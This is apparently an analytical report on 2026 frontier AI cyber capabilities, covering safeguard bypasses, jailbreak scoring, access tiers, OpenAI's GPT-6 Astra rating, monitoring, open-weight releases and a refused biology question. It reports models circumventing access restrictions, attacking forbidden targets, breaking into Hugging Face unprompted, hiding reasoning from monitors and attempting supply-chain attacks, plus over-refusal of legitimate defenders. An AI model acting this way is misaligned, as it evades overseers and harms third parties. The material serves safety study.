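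The argument has two weaknesses. First, a flaw is much easier to find when you know where to look, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much direction it gave the other models. Second, the technique got past a safeguard even if it yielded little, and the outputs in the report don't establish the most it could have yielded. Anthropic could answer that its safeguards have several layers, and that this technique only reached requests in the safety margin, which the classifier blocks although they are probably harmless. Settling the dispute would require trying the technique on many harder tasks, especially building exploits that only Mythos-class models can build. Neither side has published such a test.

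Anthropic settled the matter by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the gain in security doesn't justify the extra false alarms, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The attacker still gets the answer unless Opus's own safeguards block the request. The new classifier makes more sense if the government was right that the technique could have unlocked more.

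In his statement on lifting the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. This wording suggests that the department thought the changes had reduced the risk. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, building on its work around the executive order of 2 June.

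### Scoring a jailbreak against what already exists

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because there was no agreed way of measuring how serious a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores four things:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
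- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it.

The first item can end the scoring. If a technique adds nothing to existing tools, its level is 0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

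If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the bypass it describes should also score 0. Anthropic has therefore proposed a scale that would have supported its own side in a dispute about a jailbreak. That is a reason to examine the scale carefully but not to reject it, because the urgency of responding to a single finding should depend on marginal risk. The rule is least convincing for a broad technique that has been little tested. If researchers have tried it only on easy tasks, a zero for capability gain may just reflect their choice of tasks.

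### Finding flaws becomes allowed

In the same document, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four classes. It prohibits ransomware and other malware outright. On Fable 5, it also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes building exploits and penetration testing, until it can better identify trustworthy users. Most low-risk dual use should get through, although the safety margin still catches a large part of it. Benign work such as debugging should also get through.

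Finding vulnerabilities fell into two of these classes. Anthropic wanted to allow searches for flaws that other models could find and block searches for flaws that only the best experts or Fable could find. This again follows the marginal-risk principle and is sensible in theory, but a classifier can't easily determine from a request to check some code whether the code contains a flaw that a weaker model would miss.

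Anthropic set a clearer limit for its next models. According to the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic kept Fable 5's safeguards but let users search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Everyone may use Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, to find flaws in source code, but not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that computers run. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code are usually defenders, while attackers often have only the binary. Ordinary users of Fable 5.1 still cannot use it to build exploits.

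Anthropic's tests of the underlying models support this division. In the open-source test, a model has to find a flaw in a patched program and then get as close as it can to controlling the program. The Firefox test gives the model known crashes and 250 attempts to turn them into exploits.

| Model | Found a flaw in open-source software | Took full control there | Working Firefox exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
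| Opus 5 | 79.4% of trials | 4 times | 131 of 250 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 times | 221 of 250 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 times | 245 of 250 |

The three models are equally good at finding flaws but differ greatly in how well they exploit them. Opus 5 was already public and allowed to search source code, so letting Fable 5.1 do the same adds little risk. Anthropic withholds the ability to exploit flaws, in which the new model is far ahead. But the first column counts only how often a model found any flaw, so it could hide a difference in how subtle or serious the flaws were, which is what the July policy was about.

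The division between source code and binaries is a cruder way to separate defenders from attackers. Some of the world's most important software, including Linux, OpenBSD and FFmpeg, is open source, so attackers can read the same code as defenders. A hospital that wants to check a supplier's program, however, may have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries for vulnerabilities.

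Anthropic's policy allows at least some demonstrations of software flaws. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 files with known flaws. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, all within the policy, but never to write a working exploit. CyberDualEval's experts would call some demonstrations nearly attacks, so the protection from a policy that draws the line at exploits depends on how much more work it would take to turn each demonstration into one.

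Trajectory Labs tested the same boundary by hand for about 74 hours. Its testers didn't get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They did get one in each of four sessions where a second, weaker model did the critical part. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results unaided, but the document doesn't report a test of that.

If the Amazon researchers were working with source code in June, any customer is now allowed to ask Fable 5.1 for most of what they got from Fable 5. The same behaviour would then have gone from a national security matter to a product feature within months. The order may still have been right when it was issued, because more models could find such flaws by September.

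### What the safeguards cost on ordinary work

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so any difference between their scores on an ordinary task should come from the safeguards. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows this comparison on 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer. The tasks emphasize engineering and science, including physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs.

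| Model | Score | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 |

Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1, so it fails at about one in 12 of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 would complete. The safeguards reduce the new model's lead over Opus 5 by more than half, from 8.6 points to 3.5.

Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The number of trials suggests about 1.9 for Mythos 5.1 and 1.6 for Fable 5.1, and the error of the gap follows from these:

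$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{1.9^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 2.5$$

The gap is about twice its standard error, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. Anthropic ran each task 10 or 15 times, so the result for these 66 tasks is somewhat more certain than the standard error indicates. The result is less certain for other kinds of work, because a few tasks that happen to trigger the classifiers could account for most of the gap.

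The loss probably falls on a minority of users. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Fable 5, reports that 20.9% of its trials on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench triggered a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If Fable 5.1 fell back equally often, a gap of 5.1 points would mean that each fallback lowered the chance of success by about 24 points, while the other four-fifths of trials were unaffected. Fable 5.1's actual fallback rate may well be lower, since Anthropic had reduced its false positives.

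Anthropic also tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, where models rebuild a program from its documentation and binary. With the classifiers on, the agents fell back to a weaker model for at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but the weaker model handled under 1% of all turns. The fallback would therefore seem a much bigger problem to a customer who counts interrupted projects than to one who counts interrupted requests.

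The Terminal-Bench gap is one of the few published measurements of how much safeguards hinder people who are neither attackers nor security researchers. It doesn't separate the effect of the cyber classifiers from that of the biology classifiers, and some of the tasks involve biology. A developer could easily report the fallback rate for each type of task, which would show where a more precise classifier would help most.

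### Verified access and Fable 5.2

On 6 October Anthropic reorganised access for defenders. Its Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. Project Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. The change replaces a list of chosen partners with an application process open to anyone qualified, and gives Anthropic some of the control over users that it said in July it was waiting for.

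Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, keeps the basic arrangement. *Claude Fable 5.2* says that requests flagged by the cyber safeguards still go to Opus 4.8, and that security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of 70 scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is far too small to distinguish from zero, since the test's standard error was around four points in September. It doesn't show that the safeguards have stopped lowering Fable's scores, because the tasks differ from those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. In September Anthropic reported only Fable 5.1's score on the science test, so there is no earlier gap to compare.

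The same page shows that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and 78.3% on two cybersecurity tests. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% and 81.3% with its safeguards off. Two months after Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1's cyber skills to vetted users, its everyday model was slightly better at the same skills, and only the classifiers kept ordinary customers from using them.

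## GPT-6 Astra: public release of a model rated Critical for cyberattack

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in cybersecurity, the most severe level in its Preparedness Framework. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI made Astra available within days to everyone on its main paid ChatGPT plans. It relied on safeguards to keep most of these users from using the cyberattack capabilities that led to the rating.

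### What Critical means

A *zero-day* is a flaw that a program's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. A *hardened* system is one with extra defences against attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
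- It can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Critical differs from High, the level below, in how well defended the targets are, how many of them the model can break, and how little help it needs. Zero-days alone don't separate the two levels. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* summarises High as the level at which a model could enable working zero-day exploits or assist stealthy intrusions into companies. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High because it could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on its own.

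The rating also means that OpenAI has to protect the model during development, whereas a High model needs adequate protection only before release. OpenAI therefore encrypted Astra's parameters, restricted the model's network access, monitored all its work as an agent inside the company, and paused any work that didn't yet meet the new rules. The framework doesn't forbid OpenAI to develop or sell a Critical model. As with a High model, OpenAI can release it if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

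OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, also describes a two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's. The pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, so it doesn't show what the company would have done in response to the rating alone.

### The tests behind the rating

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with public benchmarks, two internal benchmarks and supervised attacks on real software. It also commissioned tests from Irregular, a security company. Anthropic had already used two of the same benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, to test Mythos Preview.

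| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same for 20 newer flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in widely used software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what compiled programs do | 55.9% | 88.0% |
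| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 components like those OpenAI uses internally | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

The smallest gain is on SEC-bench Pro, which measures how well models find flaws, and the gains in exploiting flaws are larger. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern.

OpenAI doubts Astra's perfect score because it thinks the model may have seen some of the old flaws in training. It cites an example in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. The second row covers only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

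It would be wrong to conclude that Astra's real score is 39% instead of 100%, because the two numbers seem to measure different things. On the older test, a flaw counts as fully solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the newer one, each of the 20 flaws would be worth five percentage points, so a score of 39% can't be a simple count of solved flaws. It is presumably an average over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in five is

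$$1-(1-p)^5$$

For $p = 0.39$ this is 92%, so scoring by the best of five would bring Astra's result on new flaws fairly close to its result on old ones. The real figure would be lower, since attempts at the same flaw tend to fail together. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with $p = 0.055$, the same calculation gives 25%, far below the 78.5% Sol scored on the older test. Partial credit accounts for some of that difference, but the old flaws still seem to have been easier, or familiar.

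### From scores to a category

OpenAI has numerical cut-offs for its biology tests but gives none for the cyber tests, so no score in the table made Astra Critical. Based on early results and expert assessments, the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it believed Astra had reached that level.

The supervised attacks match the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser, a goal and ordinary research tools, and stepped in only to ensure safety and check results. After 29 hours the model had a working attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual defences, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating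 system, the model went from an ordinary user account to full control of the system within 12 hours.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes two. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, some of them zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra would arguably have stayed at High on Irregular's evidence alone.

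OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating anyway. A model that fails a test might pass it with more time or better tools. In its own tests, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. A mistaken Critical rating mostly causes delay and inconvenience. But because the category depends on what a company takes "many" and "hardened" to mean, a company could also interpret it generously next time.

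OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the tests that inform the Critical rating from "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which results counted. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that both models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol, its lower-cost alternative to Astra, High when it released the model on 22 September, so the Sol line went from High to Critical in eight weeks.

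### The same score as a selling point

The first paragraph of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 100% score on ExploitBench among the model's achievements, between a puzzle benchmark and its skill at using a computer. The paragraph also lists cybersecurity among the fields in which Astra is the state of the art. The end of the post includes five of the tests in the table above, in the same format as the scores for coding and office work.

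The doubts about old flaws appear much later in the post, in the cybersecurity section. There, OpenAI also explains that it ran ExploitBench without the safeguards customers get, and that the released model refuses to write even a proof of concept. A customer attracted by the perfect score would be paying for an ability that the product withholds. The score is still useful to the vetted defenders who can get some of that ability, and it is fair to tell them about it, but the opening paragraph presents it to everyone.

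### A simulated company network

The best outside evidence came three months after the launch, in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority. Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

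The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a test on a business network whose designers had considered likely attacks and had the security design reviewed. Most tests of this kind contain a deliberate weakness for the attacker to discover, but Zero Energy doesn't, so a model could succeed only by finding a route the designers hadn't intended.

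GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No human helped any of the models, and the institute found that both Astra models did original security research during the runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

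The model succeeded twelve times in a row on this network, so its true success rate there is probably above 78%. A model with a 78% rate would manage such a streak only about one time in 20. But the result covers only one network, and another might have no route that the model can find.

Three conditions make the result a poor guide to what would happen to a real company. The institute switched off the safeguards, so the test didn't measure the product as released. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team would have had five hours or more to notice the intruder. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. If Sol had the same extra access, the mistake doesn't explain why Sol failed and Astra succeeded, but it may have made the network easier for all the models to attack.

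For an attacker, the low cost partly makes up for these limits. Suppose a real company's defences cut the success rate to one in 20. An attacker with an unrestricted model would then need 20 attempts on average, costing about $3,400 in total. Each of the 19 failures would give the defenders a chance to notice, so alert defenders probably still matter.

A company that wants to test its own network before a criminal does would pay the same low price. The institute sees the result as support for OpenAI's Critical rating, and the result fits the second condition well because the models carried out a whole attack on a well-protected target. It also shows that the model could do the work of a penetration tester. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess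 their resilience now.

### What ordinary users and vetted defenders may do

Ordinary users may have Astra review code for security problems and write fixes, but the model refuses to write proofs of concept or exploits. OpenAI also blocks large-scale automated searches for flaws by anyone outside its trusted-access programme. This policy is stricter than Anthropic's for Fable 5.1, which permits at least some demonstrations of a flaw. It also explains why Astra's results on CyberDualEval were so close to those of a simple rule that answers requests for explanations and refuses everything else.

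Defenders who need more access can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals have to verify their identity and turn on extra account security. OpenAI's tests of the share of tasks Astra completes show that the Daybreak Blue level loosens the safeguards considerably.

| Task | Ordinary Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
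| Write a proof of concept | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate attacks on a system with permission | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Find, analyse and patch flaws | Lower than with Daybreak Blue | 100% |

Daybreak Blue still has restrictions. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests of all kinds. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of the older model, after the leading AI models had refused many defenders' requests at high rates.

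At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced skills, though OpenAI promised to open Daybreak Blue to more defenders later. The launch model gave security teams outside that group little help in checking whether a suspected flaw was real.

### Testing the safeguards and approving the release

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause a catastrophe. An attacker might get past the safeguards, or the model might break into something without anyone asking it to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The misuse scenarios OpenAI examined include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

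OpenAI combined the model's own refusals with classifiers, monitoring and account bans to limit misuse. In a test with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, Astra by itself refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused the biology and violence prompts even more often, so it did worst in the one area where it is rated Critical, though the prompts may not be equally difficult across subjects. The classifiers should stop some of what the model fails to refuse.

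OpenAI's automated attackers, which could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found some new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which include how much of its skill the model keeps when jailbroken. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how long the companies tried.

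OpenAI relied mostly on training to prevent unauthorised action, along with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard exploit tasks with an easier, off-limits target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of the trials and Astra in none. In another test, models ran into an access restriction during office work. Astra tried to get around it 19% of the time, down from 64% for Sol. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of checking each action in advance, so OpenAI accepts that some harm could happen before the monitor intervenes.

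OpenAI made the decision to release Astra internally. Its staff wrote a confidential report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Two days before the launch, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient and also said that a new round of attacks on them was under way.

### The case against releasing it

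Everyone agrees that Astra would be dangerous without its safeguards. Irregular thinks offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Critics therefore focus on whether the safeguards can be trusted, especially those meant to control the model itself.

In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding contrasts OpenAI's description of Astra as careful and respectful of boundaries with independent tests in which it exceeded its task and exposed gaps in monitoring. The launch post omits those findings. Mowshowitz makes a more general criticism of the November models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He grants that monitors that also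 check the model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

OpenAI replied in September that its evidence of evasion came from tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The system card partly contradicts the first claim. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks than when Astra wasn't told about it, when it had caught them all. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack, which is the stronger part of OpenAI's defence.

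The criticism applies more strongly to GPT-6.2. In the September card, OpenAI wrote that beyond some limit it would not accept further loss of monitorability without new ways to show that its models were aligned. In November the model was harder to monitor in some tests and more capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted what it refuses in response. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly but describes the problem as only partly mitigated. If safeguards are the whole justification for selling a Critical model, they should improve at least as fast as the model does, and on this evidence they didn't.

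### The benefit to defenders

OpenAI often mentions the benefit of Astra's cyber skills, arguing that a model that can find zero-days helps defenders fix them before attackers strike. It tested whether the safeguards preserve enough of that help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, and the company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

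But as with GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI decided whether to release Astra by asking only whether the safeguards made the risk acceptable, without comparing the risk with the benefit. The benefit did influence who gets which skills, since OpenAI would otherwise have had no reason to create Daybreak Blue. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how many attacks its restrictions prevent or how many repairs they delay. It could start by publishing the number of flaws Daybreak users have found and fixed, as Anthropic does in its public ledger.

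## Open-weight models, where access cannot be withdrawn

OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra by pointing to its safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, gives up nearly all such safeguards. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer can no longer detect misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, or withdraw the model. Anyone with the right skills can retrain a downloaded copy to stop refusing requests. Most people don't need those skills because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, one expert team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else.

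Some benefits of open-weight models also come from the developer's loss of control over them. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to another company, and a laboratory can rely on the same model being available next year.

In the rough formula for the net effect of a release, both safeguard terms ($f$ for false positives and $s$ for attacks prevented) are about zero for anyone who can remove the refusals or download a copy without them. The decision to release therefore depends on how much the model could help scientists and attackers after someone modifies it, and the refusal rate at launch is poor evidence of that.

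### gpt-oss and the worst case

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it tried to modify the larger model as a capable attacker would. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without making it less capable. Then they trained separate versions on biology and on hacking, using OpenAI's best internal methods.

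The comparison models were o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and the leading open models. The human scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models | Human mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | Within about a point | About equal to Kimi K2 | 80% (expert consensus), not reached |
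| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | 54%, not reached |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher | 36.4%, not reached |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 | |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared | |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | |

The sources differ slightly on the first row. Wallace and colleagues put the retrained model one point above o3, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model. Such a small gap is probably noise, and OpenAI's paper and model card also used slightly different versions of the model.

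Retraining helped much less with hacking than with biology. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove, and the model mostly failed for general reasons such as poor use of time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many tries may be feasible for someone searching a copy of open-source code, but would be very conspicuous on a live system.

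OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was below the High capability level. The company also argued that the marginal risk was small, because on most biology tests some other open model scored about as well.

The comparison was cautious in that OpenAI retrained only its own model and tested its rivals as they were, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already get from the rivals. But the argument is weakest for TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin even before retraining. If failed experiments are what stop attackers, that lead matters even if the models are equal on other tests. This evidence, the strongest against OpenAI's argument, comes from a test that OpenAI added after outside reviewers asked for a measure of protocol repair whose answers weren't online.

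The baseline also changed during the assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the retrained model generally better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI concluded that they were competitive with the retrained model. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen within weeks, although the model could still do as much harm as before.

### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

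A year later, the leading open models were much better, and most of them were Chinese. The fullest government study of one is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI tested the closed models with their classifiers and similar outer safeguards turned off.

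| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Olympiad-level science problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models in science but scored only about half as high as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at building exploits. On these figures, switching to the open model would set an attacker back much more than a scientist. However, the science tests are exams, and scores near 90% leave little room to measure a better model's advantage. CAISI didn't test laboratory troubleshooting, and its biology test measured only whether models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

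GLM-5.2 answered those biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. CAISI warns that all these results understate how easily people could misuse the model, since its users can remove the refusals altogether.

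Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this.

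The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI network of this kind only three months earlier. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to over 40%, and nobody was defending the network. Still, a year before, the worst-case version of gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network, most of which were easy.

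AISI puts open models' overall lag in hacking skill behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to prepare between the release of a closed model and the arrival of similar skills without safeguards. AISI doesn't assume that open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April as quickly, and Kimi K3's failure to run its own code suggests that they hadn't by July. Price is not much of a barrier. A full-length attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

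### How small steps add up

How much Kimi K3 added to the risk depends on which models one takes as already available. It added eight percentage points on ExploitBench in one month compared with the open model GLM-5.2, but nothing compared with the closed models GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. For an attacker without special access, the open models are the better baseline, because the public could not freely use GPT-5.5 to build exploits and had no access to Mythos Preview.

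Developers of closed models make the reverse comparison. In June, Anthropic cited an earlier Kimi model in arguing that a bypass of its own safeguards had given attackers nothing new. Each side can thus point to what the other's models can do, open developers to justify a release and closed developers to justify looser safeguards. Each decision can be right on its own while together they keep increasing what everyone can do.

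Open models alone can also produce the "boiling frog" effect. If the best one scores 30% on TroubleshootingBench and each new release adds three points, the third release passes the 36.4% expert mark and the seventh passes 50%. Actual releases have followed a somewhat similar pattern. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was still weaker than leading American models at hacking and software tasks but better than earlier open models, and the same was true of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

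Wallace and colleagues saw the problem and warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before assessing marginal risk. If $c_n$ is the capability of the best open model after the $n$th release, a developer would then have to meet two conditions:

$$c_n - c_{n-1} \le d \quad\text{and}\quad c_n \le L$$

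Here $d$ is the largest acceptable step and $L$ is a limit that doesn't change when competitors release models. OpenAI in effect checked both for gpt-oss. The finding that the retrained model was below High is the stronger part of its case, because the marginal-risk argument alone would have justified releasing a much more dangerous model if a rival had published one first.

A fixed limit is hard for one developer to keep alone, though. Once a rival has published a model above $L$, holding back a similar one protects hardly anybody and deprives honest users of a choice. The limit works only if nearly all the developers able to exceed it respect it. The limit could reasonably rise if society gets better at stopping attacks, for example by screening DNA synthesis orders.

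Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets fixed red lines that suspend a release if crossed, and its capability thresholds are lower for open models than for closed ones. But for models well below the closed frontier, it recommends only light measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance. This rule is convenient for Z.ai, whose models usually trail the American ones. The closed frontier also moves quickly, so a model well below it in 2027 could be stronger than anything available in 2025.

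The framework's more useful proposal is staged release. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot withdraw weights once they are published, so a developer that is unsure can wait without losing the option to release. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. This gives defenders a head start much like Project Glasswing's, if the delay is long enough for them to fix vulnerabilities.

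### A question that Claude refused

Open models also change what a refusal achieves. Bede Constantinides, who posted the September comparison on bede.im, ran it with Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question and graded the answers. The question was how a common method of removing human DNA from patient samples works, which matters to laboratories that look for infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models' results are listed below by how much effort the user told them to spend.

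| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tried |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70% | Not available |

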